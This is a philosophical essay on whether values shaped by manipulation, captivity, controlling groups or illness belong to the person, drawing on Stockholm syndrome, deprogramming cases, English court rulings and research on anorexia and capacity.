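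Other philosophers put conditions on the approval. One possible condition is that the person can still question and revise her attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains the reasoning behind such theories, which is that if an education has taken away someone's ability to question her own attitudes, the people who educated her are governing her. This condition rules out crude indoctrination but not Weimer's manipulator, who leaves that ability intact. Christman's rule against distorted reflection might exclude his influence, but only with a list of bad influences, which the origin test could not supply.

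Real manipulators, though, rarely replace all of a person's values. The hostage still loves her mother, dislikes cruelty and expects people to tell her the truth. We can therefore ask whether she would approve of her new loyalty by standards she held before the kidnapping and still holds. If her captor has lied to her about the police, her own expectation of honesty counts against the loyalty. To apply this version, we need to know which of her values are older than the influence, but we don't need a theory of which influences are bad. It gives no answer for Beth, who kept no relevant values from her old life, and perhaps there is none.

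### Does it help if she is grateful afterwards?

People who override someone's values often predict that she will thank them later, and sometimes she does. Her thanks seem to be the best possible endorsement, because they come from the person herself after she has seen how things turned out.

A man is sincerely grateful to a stranger who pulled him off Mill's damaged bridge, which he had believed was safe. A woman is sincerely grateful to her family, who took her out of a religious group, kept her in a remote house and argued with her day and night until she gave up the faith. The man is grateful because he wants to stay alive, as he already did when he stepped onto the bridge. The woman is grateful because of the secular values that her family's treatment gave her. If her gratitude justifies what her family did, then Beth's gratitude justifies what the dean did, and a captor can justify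 any kidnapping by continuing it until the hostage is glad.

The family might answer that they restored values she had held at twenty. If so, her gratitude counts for more than Beth's. But then the older values justify what the family did, if anything does, and her gratitude is only evidence that she still holds them.

Doctors can switch deep brain stimulation off, which allows an unusually clean comparison of a patient's values with and without it. Some patients become apathetic after the operation. Such a patient may sincerely want to continue because she no longer cares about what she has lost. Pugh, writing with Hannah Maslen and Julian Savulescu, would give this preference much less weight, especially if she says something different when the stimulator is off. They want patients to reflect on the changes both with the stimulator on and with it off. If a patient approves of a change in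 both states, her approval is not simply an effect of the current.

Most interventions cannot be switched off, but one can sometimes ask people beforehand whether they want the change. If a patient agrees to treatment because she wants to be rid of a desire, and is later glad that it is gone, she is glad for a reason she had before the treatment.

Being glad of an outcome is also different from thinking that someone had the right to bring it about. A woman whose parents forced her to marry at eighteen may love her children so much that she cannot wish her life had gone otherwise, and still think that her parents wronged her. A patient can be glad to be alive and still believe that the doctors should not have held her down. Gratitude also comes after the decision, so people deciding whether to intervene can only predict it, and they have to allow for those who will resent the intervention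 for the rest of their lives.

### Has she held the value long enough?

A stability test depends only on whether the value lasts, so it avoids the question of who is doing the approving. People often apply a similar test to each other. If a drunk man announces at midnight that he is leaving his job to become a priest, his friends wait until morning before taking him seriously. A sensible solicitor makes a client who has just quarrelled with her brother wait before cutting him out of her will. The test also detects ambivalence, in which a person swings between two views and reports whichever is stronger when asked.

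Michael Bratman offers a deeper reason to care about how long someone has held a value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his theory, a person's long-term plans and policies have the authority to represent her point of view because they connect her activities over time, and such connections are part of what makes her the same person from year to year. A policy of working after dinner, for example, connects hundreds of evenings in a way that a sudden wish to go out does not. Bratman can therefore object to overnight brainwashing because it breaks the connections between a person and her past.

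He has more difficulty with an example from Derk Pereboom, in which manipulators program a person long before she acts, perhaps at birth. If they program her long-term plans too, they don't disrupt any earlier plans, and the ones she has will give her life as much continuity as anyone else's.

Indoctrination is usually closer to Pereboom's example than to Beth's single night. Someone who joins a controlling group as a teenager may hold its values firmly for the rest of her life, and a child who grows up in one has never held any others. The more thoroughly a group indoctrinates its members, the better their values will do on a stability test.

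The test also fails people whose values are sincere but new. Suppose a cardiologist loses a patient, realises she has been practising mainly for the money, and within a month leaves for a rural clinic. It would be strange to tell her that she must wait a few years before her new commitment is her own. Or suppose a man became a Jehovah's Witness last week and refuses a transfusion he needs today. He has no record of living by this value, but his refusal may well be more his own than that of a lifelong member who has never thought about the matter.

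Stability across circumstances is better evidence that a value is a person's own than how long it has lasted. Someone with bipolar disorder might decide in every manic episode for twenty years that money is trivial and give it away, but never think so in any other state of mind. Similarly, if a woman has not spent a night away from her group since she joined, her years there show only what she values under those conditions. However, some changes of circumstances are not fair tests. A pacifist who hits back after a week of beatings has not shown that his pacifism was never real.

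The psychiatrist Abraham Rudnik suggests that when a patient's refusal of treatment may come from depression, clinicians compare what the patient wants now with what they wanted about treatment when they were not depressed. This is a sensible way to use stability when an illness comes and goes. But White notes that it does not exclude every refusal that comes from depression, because someone whose depression is ingrained may want the same thing year after year.

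### Does the value fit the rest of her?

An identity test asks whether a value fits the rest of the person, but philosophers disagree about what the rest of the person consists of. The encyclopedia entry *Authenticity* (2014) contrasts self-discovery with self-creation. On self-discovery views, which the entry associates with Charles Taylor among others, each of us has something like a true self, a set of traits that define us whether we like them or not. On self-creation views, which draw heavily on Sartre, a person's highest values and commitments define her, so she can authentically decide to change almost everything else. David DeGrazia adds that she must be honest with herself and others about who she is.

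The two approaches can lead to different judgments about someone whose unease with the world disappears when she takes Prozac. Carl Elliott worries that the drug may have removed a discontent that reflected something true about her life. DeGrazia replies that if she does not identify with her discontent, she does not betray herself by getting rid of it.

On Christman's revised test, a value is a person's own unless reflecting on its history would alienate her from it. In his 2009 version, she reflects in light of her practical identity as it has developed over time. This identity consists of the roles, ties and commitments through which she understands herself and decides what to do, such as being a mother or a Quaker. To be alienated, she must disapprove of the value, feel it as a constraint and want to be rid of it. An ambitious man who wishes he were less ambitious can therefore still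 count his ambition as his own. The result must also hold across a variety of circumstances. Because the test requires only the absence of alienation, people need not approve of everything they are. But a group can train its members never to feel alienated from what it taught them, so Christman still needs his older condition that nothing distort the reflection.

White prefers a conception of the self that she calls broadly Lockean, in which a person is a set of enduring, overlapping values, beliefs and desires. A woman of fifty may share few convictions with herself at fifteen, but each year she kept most of those she had the year before. A desire is authentic if it reflects this enduring set or coheres with it. White thinks this solves the problem of authority, because the enduring elements are the person. She also thinks it stops the regress, because it makes no sense to ask whether those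 elements are authentic to the person.

White applies the view to two beliefs that Faden and Beauchamp had left unresolved. One patient believes that he will go to hell if he accepts a blood transfusion. Another knows that half of the patients who have his operation die, but is sure that he will survive because he is a fighter. Doctors may find both beliefs unreasonable. But the first man has built his life around his religion, so White thinks his doctor should not scrutinize his belief. The second man wants to live, and misjudging the odds may defeat that aim, so his doctor has good reason to challenge him.

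The weak point is the claim that we need not ask whether a person's enduring values are authentic, since we do want to know this when she got them from a captor. White accepts the parallel consequence for illness, that anorexic or depressive values can last long enough to become part of the patient's self.

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu developed their theory for deep brain stimulation, and it puts more weight on how values change. Following Laura Ekstrom, they take the true self to consist of the values and rational beliefs that cohere with one another. These attitudes tend to last because the person has reasons for them, and she can defend them and feel comfortable owning them. She can change radically and remain authentic if the change makes sense to her in light of something she already valued. In their example, the ghosts show Scrooge that he will die alone and despised, and this moves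 him because he already thought it a bad way to die. A person may replace all her values over a lifetime, as long as she relies on some of them while she changes the others.

They also distinguish the authenticity of traits from the authenticity of values. A seventy-year-old man with Parkinson's disease became hypersexual after his operation. Whenever the urges passed, he was dismayed by them, so he could weigh them against the relief from his symptoms, as he would any other side effect. The apathetic patient is in a worse position because the treatment has altered the values she would judge it by.

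Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill think that a person's true self depends on what she is like now. Someone who has had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder for decades would fit her history best by continuing to have it, yet we might think that she would be more herself without it. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu reply that having symptoms for a long time doesn't mean having valued them. A woman who has washed her hands compulsively for thirty years may have hated it throughout. They add that if only the present counts, we have nothing to check a person's present values against.

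The disagreement has practical consequences when a patient moves back and forth between two sets of values. Nyholm and O'Neill suggest that if one set falls within the range people generally regard as reasonable, that is a reason to think it expresses her true self. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu object that authenticity is supposed to protect individuality, and that doctors could use this rule to impose their own view of a patient's good while claiming to respect her autonomy. The objection seems right, but they have no easy answer of their own for a patient with two coherent sets of values, since she would have to use one set to choose between them.

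Their requirement that change be intelligible rules out what the dean did overnight, but perhaps not what a patient recruiter could do in three years. He might start with a student's wish to help the poor and show her that his group runs a good soup kitchen. Later he persuades her that she could help more people if she lived in the group's house, and later still that her parents' doubts are selfish. Each change makes sense to her in light of what she valued before. A lie about the soup kitchen might violate the requirement, because her beliefs have to be rational, but a recruiter who chooses his facts carefully may never need to lie.

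Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope criticise accounts based on autonomous or wholehearted endorsement for a different reason. Many people with bipolar disorder wonder whether what they are feeling comes from the illness, the medication or themselves. Someone in this position wants to know which desires are really hers so that she can decide which to endorse. It doesn't help to tell her that whatever she endorses wholeheartedly, or after careful reflection, will be authentic. Erler and Hope conclude that an adequate account must include significant elements of a true self that people can discover. They also acknowledge, as Lucas (2015) points out in *Authenticity and Historicity*, that Taylor's account of authenticity is in tension with DeGrazia's.

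This criticism is strong when a person is torn, but weaker when she is wholehearted, because a doctor who finds that she is wholehearted has still learned something about her, even if she could not have used the same test to make up her mind. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu think that they can also help a person who is torn, without supposing that she has a hidden essence. She can examine how each desire fits with her long-held values, and how she came to hold those values.

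### Ten years in a closed group

Helen is thirty-four. At twenty-four she was a nurse with no religion. She argued about politics with her sister and was saving up to see South America. A colleague invited her to a meeting of a small religious community, and within a year she had moved in. Older members took away her phone. Whenever she expressed doubts, they sat up with her at night until she withdrew them. She now looks after the community's sick and teaches its children, and she says she has never been happier. She believes that people outside are lost, and she has not answered her sister's letters for six years.

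| Test | What decides it | Is Helen's devotion her own? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | How she came to be devoted | Probably not, since members wore down her doubts |
| Endorsement, as she is now | Whether she wants the devotion to guide her | Yes |
| Endorsement, if informed | Whether she would approve, knowing why she has it | Yes by the community's standards, perhaps not by those she arrived with |
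| Stability over time | How long she has held it | Yes, after ten years |
| Stability across circumstances | Whether it survives a change of surroundings | Unknown, since she has not lived elsewhere since joining |
| Identity, judged by her earlier life | Fit with the nurse of twenty-four | Mostly not, though she still cares for the sick |
| Identity, judged by her present life | Fit with her work, friends and beliefs today | Yes |

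The devotion counts as Helen's own under tests based only on how she is now, but mostly not under tests that include the time before she joined. Another ten years would widen this gap, because the devotion would be more stable and fit her life even better, while its origin would be just as bad.

Her concern for the sick is older than her devotion, so she can judge the community by a standard it did not give her. Suppose she learns that the elders once kept a dying child away from hospital. If this horrifies her, informed endorsement and fit with her earlier life both count against the devotion. If she thinks the elders were right, she may have made the faith fully her own, or the community may have changed her concern for the sick as well. We cannot use the four tests to decide which happened unless we already know how to tell whether a person changed her own values or others changed them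 for her.

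## What do Stockholm syndrome and controlling groups show?

If other people can change someone's values, this seems most likely to happen in captivity. The usual example is Stockholm syndrome, a supposed tendency of hostages to side with their captors, named after a bank robbery in Stockholm.

### The siege of 1973

On 23 August 1973, an escaped convict called Jan-Erik Olsson walked into a bank in Stockholm and opened fire with a submachine gun. He took four employees hostage, three women and a man. He demanded three million kronor and the release of Clark Olofsson, a notorious bank robber who had once shared his cell. The government agreed to bring Olofsson from prison to the bank. All four hostages survived the siege, which ended on the sixth day when police sprayed gas into the bank and the two men surrendered.

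The Taipei Times (2023) quotes one of them, 23-year-old Kristin Enmark, telling the prime minister, Olof Palme, by telephone that she trusted the robbers completely and was afraid of the police. She pleaded with him to let her leave with the robbers in a getaway car. The hostages later refused to testify against them. Nils Bejerot, a psychiatrist who was advising the police, explained this as a kind of brainwashing. According to Time, he outlined the idea to the press, and other psychiatrists, psychologists and hostage negotiators later developed it.

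Bejerot was hardly a neutral observer. The New World's *The bank robbery that created Stockholm syndrome 50 years on* reports that Enmark had criticised him to radio journalists from inside the vault, and he refused to speak to her while she was captive. She and another hostage, Elisabeth Oldgren, refused to meet him after their release.

Enmark's own explanation is much simpler. In her book about the siege, she describes being caught between two death threats, one from the robber and one from the police. Olofsson promised nothing would happen to her, and she decided to believe him. She denies being attracted to him and says he was her chance of survival because he protected her from Olsson. The two had a love affair years later, but there is no evidence of one in the vault.

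Her fear of the police was reasonable. Eric Ronnegard, a police superintendent, later wrote that so many officers surrounded the bank that they were a real threat to the hostages, one of whom could have been shot. Strentz's *Law Enforcement Policy and Ego Defenses of the Hostage* (1979), an FBI bulletin article, cites research showing that most hostage deaths and injuries happen during the police assault. By Enmark's account, which Wikipedia's *Stockholm syndrome* takes from a book by the journalist Jess Hill, Palme refused to negotiate with criminals and told her to be content that she would have died at her post.

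None of this requires Enmark to have acquired new values. She wanted to stay alive both before the robbery and in the vault, but she changed her mind about who was likely to kill her, and she had fairly good evidence for her new opinion. The diagnosis still gave everyone else a reason to discount it. Salon's *Is Stockholm syndrome real* (2017) quotes her on the effect of saying she has a syndrome: "you don't have to pay attention to what they say."

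### How strong is the evidence for a syndrome?

In a 2008 systematic review of the literature on Stockholm syndrome, researchers found only twelve papers that met their inclusion criteria, most of them case reports. Nobody had validated any diagnostic criteria, and papers used the term in different ways. The reviewers also compared five widely reported cases and found four features in common, but warned that these similarities might reflect which cases journalists and journals choose to publish.

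The FBI's figures suggest that hostages rarely side with their captors. In 1999 its database covered more than 1,200 hostage and barricade incidents, and 92 per cent of the victims had reportedly shown no sign of Stockholm syndrome. Some of the other 8 per cent had only become angry with the police, usually because negotiations were slow. Without them, the share who showed any sign of attachment falls to 5 per cent. However, these figures are based on how hostages behaved, and some may have shown affection they didn't feel.

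The main psychiatric manuals do not list Stockholm syndrome. In the University of Gloucestershire's *‘Stockholm Syndrome’ label unfairly blames survivors, forensic psychologist warns on 53rd anniversary* (2026), Amy Grubb accepts that victims sometimes defend their captors or distrust their rescuers, but objects to calling this an illness when it may be a sensible way to stay alive.

Strentz's best evidence suggests that Stockholm syndrome is not automatic, although he believed in the syndrome and compared it to the knee reflex. In September 1976, Croatian nationalists hijacked a flight from New York. They let 34 passengers off in Newfoundland after about three hours and held most of the others for about 25 hours, until the hijackers surrendered in Paris. Interviewers later spoke to the crew and all but two of the passengers. They expected only those held longer to sympathise with the hijackers,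 but the length of captivity made no difference. Passengers whom the hijackers had physically abused wanted the maximum penalty, and so did some who had slept through most of the flight. Those who had talked with the hijackers about their cause often felt great sympathy, whether they got off early or late, and some started a defence fund.

So the passengers' feelings depended on how the hijackers had treated them and what they had heard. This suggests that they were using their judgement, although they had only selected evidence to go on. One woman, who knew by then that the bombs on the plane had been fakes, called the hijackers "really great guys". But the hijackers had also left a real bomb in New York, which killed a police officer and seriously injured three others.

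Long captivity does not reliably produce a bond either. Tupamaro guerrillas in Uruguay held the British ambassador, Geoffrey Jackson, for 244 days. According to Strentz, Jackson continued to conduct himself as an ambassador, and this impressed his guards so much that his captors had to keep replacing them.

### Pretending, judging and changing

People use "Stockholm syndrome" for at least three different things, and only one of them is relevant to whether a person's values are her own.

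A captive may only be pretending to submit. In *Understanding Resistance Among Survivors of Domestic Violence and Abuse*, a British study, one woman explained that she kept silent because it calmed her partner's anger, and meanwhile she gradually planned her way out. She might have looked submissive to a visitor, but her silence served the values she already had.

A captive may sincerely side with her captor because she thinks he is less dangerous than the police, as Enmark did. If a hostage wrongly believes that the police will shoot her as soon as she comes out, her mistake is about a fact, and the remedy is to give her good reason to believe otherwise.

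Finally, a captive may come to care about different things. *SPECTRA*, a 2026 paper on relational violence in India, draws on Judith Herman's account of captivity, in which a person under prolonged control can come to meet her abuser's demands willingly and even gratefully. *A Case of Post-traumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD) Complicated by Stockholm Syndrome* describes a woman whose abusive former husband had stabbed her. As treatment relieved her symptoms, she began to empathize with him and feel attached to him. The report suggests that relief at having survived may have turned into gratitude. This is a single case, but it is hard to explain as pretence, since her feelings for him grew stronger as her fear subsided.

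Even sincere attachment can form without a change of values. A woman can love a man and still think what he did to her was vile. But a hostage who tells the police that her captor's cause is just has also changed her view of what matters.

Patty Hearst, the newspaper heiress kidnapped by the Symbionese Liberation Army in 1974, seemed to have converted to her captors' cause. She took a new name, denounced her family and helped the group rob banks. After her arrest she said she had acted out of fear for her life, but the jury did not believe her. If she was telling the truth, she had never changed her values and needed a defence of duress. If she had really converted, the question was whether her new values were her own, given that her captors had kept her blindfolded in a cupboard for weeks. Her public statements at the time would have been the same in either case.

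People who start by pretending can also change without noticing. Several women in the British study had given up hobbies during the relationship. Some stopped deliberately to avoid conflict, but others stopped without thinking, because they were always busy keeping their partner happy. A woman who stops painting for that reason may find after ten years that she no longer wants to paint.

Bailey, Dugard and colleagues (2023), in *Appeasement*, propose that survivors and clinicians replace the term "Stockholm syndrome" with "appeasement", meaning behaviour that calms a captor and so reduces the risk of injury. Jaycee Dugard, a co-author, was kidnapped at eleven and held for eighteen years. The new term doesn't imply that the victim is ill, and Grubb favours it too. She points out that police negotiators build rapport with dangerous people for much the same reason. Schlote (2023), in *History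 of the term 'appeasement'*, disputes Bailey and colleagues' account of the concept's origin.

Appeasement describes the silent woman's behaviour well. But Bailey and colleagues attribute it to reflexive mechanisms in the nervous system, and Grubb agrees that it may happen without conscious thought. A captive who appeases by reflex may not know whether she means what she says. Appeasement explains how the woman's behaviour began but doesn't settle whether she has since come to believe in it.

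### Parents, deprogrammers and the Unification Church

In the 1970s, many American parents were sure that new religious groups had changed their children's values. Some hired deprogrammers, who seized a member, held him in a house or motel room and argued with him until he gave up the faith. Since this usually involved kidnapping, other parents first asked a court for a conservatorship, an order that puts one adult under another's control. Judges normally made such orders for people who could not look after themselves, but California law at the time also covered anyone likely to be deceived by "artful or designing persons".

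*Katz v. Superior Court* (1977) concerned five members of the Unification Church, founded by Sun Myung Moon in Korea. All five were in their twenties. Their parents claimed that the church had used coercive persuasion on them, and a psychiatrist and a psychologist gave evidence supporting the claim. A judge in San Francisco gave the parents control of them for thirty days so that deprogrammers could work on them.

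The Court of Appeal overturned the orders. It found the law too vaguely worded to justify taking away an adult's liberty. It also held that the state could not detain believers for treatment in this way unless they were gravely disabled, which roughly means unable to provide for their basic needs. The court was also concerned that a judge who has to decide whether faith or coercive persuasion produced a conversion is already questioning the validity of the faith.

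That last argument is a little too strong, because a judge can find out whether recruiters locked the doors or kept people awake without evaluating their theology. But the parents were not asking the court to free their children from physical confinement. They relied heavily on how much their children had changed, and a sincere convert to any demanding religion is likely to seem different to his parents.

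One of the five, Barbara Underwood, left the church and wrote a book with her mother about getting out. If deprogramming itself produces a person's agreement, that agreement cannot justify it. Deprogrammers could also mistake pretence for success. In 1991 a group of deprogrammers held Jason Scott, an eighteen-year-old member of a Pentecostal church, for several days. He pretended to give in. When they took him to a restaurant to celebrate, he ran away and called the police, and a jury later awarded him almost five million dollars.

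Supporters of deprogramming assumed that recruits had been unable to resist. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested this by studying the Unification Church from the inside, and published the results in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). She followed about a thousand people who attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90 per cent had no further involvement. Some 8 per cent joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4 per cent were still members two years later. Most of those who left did so without help from deprogrammers.

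These figures are strong evidence against irresistible control. People at the workshops heard the same lectures and received the same intense attention, and nearly all of them went home. However, a method that fails on ninety people may still overwhelm a few others, just as some people become addicted to gambling though most who try it don't. Results from a weekend workshop are also weak evidence about the effects of ten years in a closed community like Helen's. But Barker's results do show that we can't infer from membership alone that a person was unable to refuse.

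Former members later had some success with a narrower complaint. David Molko and Tracy Leal said that recruiters in California hid their membership in the Unification Church until the two were deeply involved. In 1988 the Supreme Court of California allowed them to sue for fraud. They brought the claim themselves, and because it was about a lie, no court had to decide whose values they had held as members.

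### A refusal of blood in an English hospital

English courts have been more willing to intervene, mostly by examining a single decision rather than a whole way of life. In *Re T* (1992), T was 20 years old and 34 weeks pregnant when she was taken to hospital after a car accident. Her mother was a devout Jehovah's Witness, but T was not a member of the faith. After spending time alone with her mother, T told staff she did not want a blood transfusion. Staff reassured her that there were alternatives and that she probably wouldn't need a transfusion. She signed a refusal form that nobody explained to her. Her baby was stillborn, and she became so ill that she was sedated and put on a ventilator. Her father and her boyfriend asked a court to allow a transfusion.

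The Court of Appeal agreed that doctors could give her blood. Lord Donaldson accepted that an adult with capacity may refuse treatment for good reasons, bad reasons or none. He also accepted that relatives may try to persuade a patient, even forcefully, but her refusal counts only if she is still deciding for herself and not just saying what will satisfy somebody else. He told doctors to consider how tired, ill or drugged a patient is, and who has been talking to her, since a parent's appeal to religion can be especially hard to resist.

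Her mother's influence was only one of the grounds for setting aside T's refusal. T had also been ill and medicated, staff had given her false reassurance, and it was doubtful whether she had meant her refusal to apply if her life was at stake. *Re T* is a weak precedent for overriding values because the judges doubted that T had made this decision at all. They did not find that her religious commitment was her mother's rather than her own. If she had been a Witness since childhood, her mother's teaching would have influenced her far more deeply, but her refusal would have been much harder to set aside.

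The High Court can also protect adults who have capacity but are under someone else's control. *Re SA* (2005) concerned a profoundly deaf woman of eighteen whose family was likely to arrange a marriage for her in Pakistan. She was happy to have an arranged marriage but wanted to keep living in England. Mr Justice Munby held that the court could act where constraint, coercion or undue influence might prevent a vulnerable adult from choosing freely. His order left her free to marry but was meant to ensure that she received information about any proposed marriage, in a form she could understand, before she agreed to it.

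The Court of Appeal confirmed this power in *DL v A Local Authority* (2012). A man in his fifties lived with his elderly parents and had allegedly threatened them, controlled their visitors and pressed his father to sign over the house. The court said the aim was to let people make up their own minds without such pressure, and the orders restrained the son.

In *Southend-on-Sea Borough Council v Meyers* (2019), a 97-year-old man had mental capacity and wanted to live with his son, whose behaviour had made it impossible for carers to look after the father safely. The judge concluded that the son's influence had undermined the father's ability to decide freely, and ordered that they not live together. The order removed that influence, but it also prevented the father from acting on a loyalty to his son that may have been as much his own as anything else he cared about.

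### How should a helper treat Irina?

In all these cases, the court first decides whether the person is choosing freely, then what to do. In *Relational Autonomy and the Social Dynamics of Paternalism*, Christman (2014) argues that this order can be misleading, because the would-be helper may affect whether the person is autonomous.

Christman imagines Irina, a young woman who has just been rescued from forced prostitution in a foreign country. She may not speak the language, and she has reason to fear both the traffickers and the police. A social worker is helping her decide what to do next. Suppose Irina is not addicted and can think through her options, but seems likely to go back to the brothel, where she will probably face violence. On the usual approach, the social worker has to find out whether Irina is autonomous, and may intervene only if she isn't.

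Christman draws on philosophers who hold that autonomy is partly relational. Catriona Mackenzie thinks a person governs her own life only if she sees herself as having the authority to judge what matters to her, and that seeing herself this way depends on recognition from others. Mackenzie describes a woman whose husband has just left her. The woman feels worthless without him and refuses the medical care she needs. She endorses her refusal on reflection, but Mackenzie thinks she lacks autonomy.

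If this is right, a social worker can make Irina less autonomous by treating her as a fool, or by keeping a polite distance when she badly needs somebody to talk to. On the usual approach, the social worker would then be allowed to override her. Christman finds this unacceptable. He concludes that helpers must value autonomy as well as respect whatever autonomy they find. Valuing it means talking through Irina's options with her in a way that helps her trust her own judgement.

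The theory has to allow for people who govern themselves without any respect from those around them. Christman discusses a runaway slave who lives among people who regard her as subhuman and still makes her way to freedom. He suggests she can do this because she carries with her the recognition of a community that once treated her as a person. Christman thinks recognition is often only something a person needs to develop the abilities autonomy requires, rather than part of autonomy itself, and that how much she needs varies.

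That weaker claim is enough for Irina's case. Nobody should gain the right to control a woman by destroying her confidence, whatever the correct definition of autonomy is. The same applies to Enmark. The psychiatrist refused to speak to her while she was a hostage and then told the press that she was not thinking for herself, which made it harder for people to take her seriously as someone who can think for herself.

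Skilful recruiters also use long, sympathetic conversations, and Christman is aware of this danger. He tells the social worker to keep her own opinion of selling sex apart from the support she gives, and he accepts that if she and Irina still disagree about values at the end, this alone does not justify overriding Irina. He does not say exactly when the conversation should end, which he thinks will be a matter of judgement.

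### Changing the influence or changing the value

One way to tell what an intervention is aimed at is to ask whether it could succeed even if the person kept her value. The order in *Re SA* would have succeeded if the young woman had received the information, thought about it and still married the man her parents chose. The same is true of the orders against the son in *DL*, and of a doctor who asks a patient's mother to leave the room and then asks the patient again what she wants. Christman's social worker also succeeds if Irina comes to trust her own judgement, even if she then makes a choice the social worker regrets.

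Deprogramming fails this test. If a member listened to every argument and kept his faith, the deprogrammers concluded that he needed more deprogramming. The conservatorships in *Katz* included separation from the church, which alone would have targeted the church's influence. But the parents wanted the thirty days so that somebody could change their children's beliefs.

The transfusion in *Re T* belongs in neither group. T was unconscious, so nobody could separate her from her mother and ask again. The judges had to either act on her refusal or set it aside, and giving her blood did not change what she believed. *Meyers* is a more uncomfortable case, because the son who pressured his father was also the person his father wanted to live with.

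Helen's sister could invite her to stay for a fortnight, give her back a telephone and answer her questions honestly, which would be milder than any court order. The visit would remove the older members' influence for a while and show whether Helen's devotion survives a change of surroundings. But Helen would have to be free to refuse, and to return to the community whenever she wished.

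## Are the values of people with anorexia their own?

Helen could spend a fortnight away from the people who had influenced her, but a woman with anorexia nervosa cannot get away from her illness like that, and she may not want to.

People with anorexia are intensely afraid of gaining weight, tend to see themselves as fat however thin they become, and eat far too little. Starvation can shrink the brain, weaken the heart and cause several organs to fail. Tarasenko-Struc calls anorexia the most dangerous psychiatric illness because many patients die of these complications or by suicide. Most patients, however, go into remission within five years.

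Psychiatrists call anorexia egosyntonic because patients tend to experience its symptoms as agreeing with their own goals. Many people with anorexia are proud of weighing so little, at least in the early years, according to *In an otherwise limitless world, I was sure of my limit*, a review of research on patients' experiences. In one study it covers, patients seemed to want therapy to help them perfect their anorexia, and hoped it would relieve their distress while they kept losing weight.

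When a patient with anorexia tells her doctor that she would rather die than gain weight, her statement may reflect what she values most, a symptom of her illness, or both.

### How many patients have capacity?

Researchers usually measure capacity with the MacCAT-T, a structured interview that tests Grisso and Appelbaum's four abilities. Few researchers have used it with people who have anorexia, as *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* points out.

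Jacinta Tan, a psychiatrist, and her colleagues gave the MacCAT-T to ten patients aged 13 to 21 and also talked to them at length. *But I Don't Feel It* (Vollmann, 2006) reports that anorexia could affect a patient's concentration, beliefs and thinking even when she did well on the test. The patients also said that their values and sense of who they were had changed. In studies of dementia, depression and schizophrenia, researchers using the MacCAT-T had classed more patients as incapable than clinicians did, but the test seemed to miss problems in patients with anorexia.

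Isis Elzakkers and colleagues later studied 70 women who were, on average, 27 years old and had been ill for almost nine years. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. On the MacCAT-T, 43 had full capacity and 25 diminished, with no result given for the other two. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites these figures against the claim that all patients with anorexia lack capacity.

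The two methods gave very similar totals, so this study did not reproduce Tan's finding that the test misses something clinicians notice. However, the two methods may have picked out different women. All 70 were patients at a specialist treatment centre, so we cannot use the figures to estimate how many of those who refuse treatment have capacity.

Some clinicians doubt that doing well in an interview is good evidence of capacity. According to *First, do no harm*, patients with anorexia are often good at listing the risks and benefits of a treatment but fail to appreciate how these apply to them. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* describes the opposite complaint, that some assessors reason in a circle by presuming incapacity because the patient has anorexia. In *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*,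 Takimoto (2022) surveyed physicians in three countries and found that about a quarter to a third believed that these patients lack capacity.

Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) quotes someone who watched an English court hearing about a patient called Pam. Pam put her case so eloquently that the observer wondered whether any patient with anorexia could count as having capacity. If refusing food shows that a patient is too ill to make that decision, no patient who refuses food could count as having the capacity to do so.

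### What patients say about themselves

Tan, the medical ethicist Tony Hope and their colleagues went on to interview 29 girls and women in southern England, and seem to have based at least three papers on the interviews. *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010) describes the participants, who were 15 to 26 years old, with about half under 17. All had anorexia or had recently had it, and they came from four treatment centres. Some were dangerously underweight when interviewed, while others had regained a normal weight.

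In interviews, almost all the participants brought up authenticity without being asked about it, according to The Hastings Center's *Study of Women with Anorexia Nervosa Finds Inner Conflicts* (2011). Many thought of anorexia as separate from their real selves. Some described a power struggle between the two, and some thought other people could help the real self win.

Hope, Tan and colleagues (2013), in *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity*, argue from interviews like these that anorexia can damage autonomy in four ways:

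- Patients have trouble controlling what they do about food.
- Anxiety can dominate their beliefs, so that their actual grounds for a decision differ from the reasons they give.
- The conflict between their feelings and the evidence makes their preferences and beliefs unstable.
- This instability leaves them unsure which preferences are really theirs.

Tarasenko-Struc objects that the participants had all accepted treatment, so it is unsurprising that they felt torn. This is slightly too strong, since two of the 29 had turned treatment down and several others had accepted it only under pressure from parents or doctors. But a study that recruits through clinics is unlikely to include a woman like E, who wants nothing to do with them.

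Patients may also learn in treatment to talk about a separate self. Many therapists encourage them to describe anorexia as something outside themselves, a technique called externalisation. In *Experiences of externalisation in recovery from Anorexia Nervosa*, former and current patients recall that they at first felt no such separation and felt misunderstood when other people talked as if there were one. A patient who later says that the illness was never really her may have discovered something about herself or adopted a way of speaking that helps her to eat. Hope's team thought that seeing anorexia as inauthentic might well be a valuable strategy for recovery, and it could work even if the view were false.

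### Pathological values

Tan and her colleagues proposed that some patients who pass the standard test still lack capacity because their refusal rests on "pathological values", which come from a mental disorder and not from the person. Scott Kim and George Szmukler have defended similar criteria. On this view, E understands her situation and reasons well about it, but she reasons from values that come from her illness and are not her own.

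This criterion judges a value by its origin and treats a disorder as the wrong kind of cause. It is attractive because it explains why E's refusal might count for less than a Jehovah's Witness's. Tarasenko-Struc replies that many values with a pathological origin do not undermine decision-making capacity. Obsessive-compulsive disorder may lead someone to value cleanliness and rigour, but she can still make her own medical decisions. Restricting the criterion to values that endanger the patient's life would require assessors to judge her values by their content, which would violate value neutrality, and the Witness's value endangers his life too.

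Tarasenko-Struc also doubts that E's devotion to thinness came from her illness, because she admired thin women years before her diagnosis. He suggests that anorexia may have crystallised values that would have organised her life anyway.

The dates are weak evidence, since people often have an illness for years before anyone diagnoses it, and E's adolescent admiration may have been an early sign. Many girls also admire thin women, but E is unusual in ranking thinness above her own life. A defender of the criterion can therefore say that the illness produced the ranking, even if it did not produce the value. They would need some way to find out whether this is true. E says that thinness gradually came to matter more to her than anything else, but we would expect her to say this whether the illness caused the change or she did.

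### The ability to value

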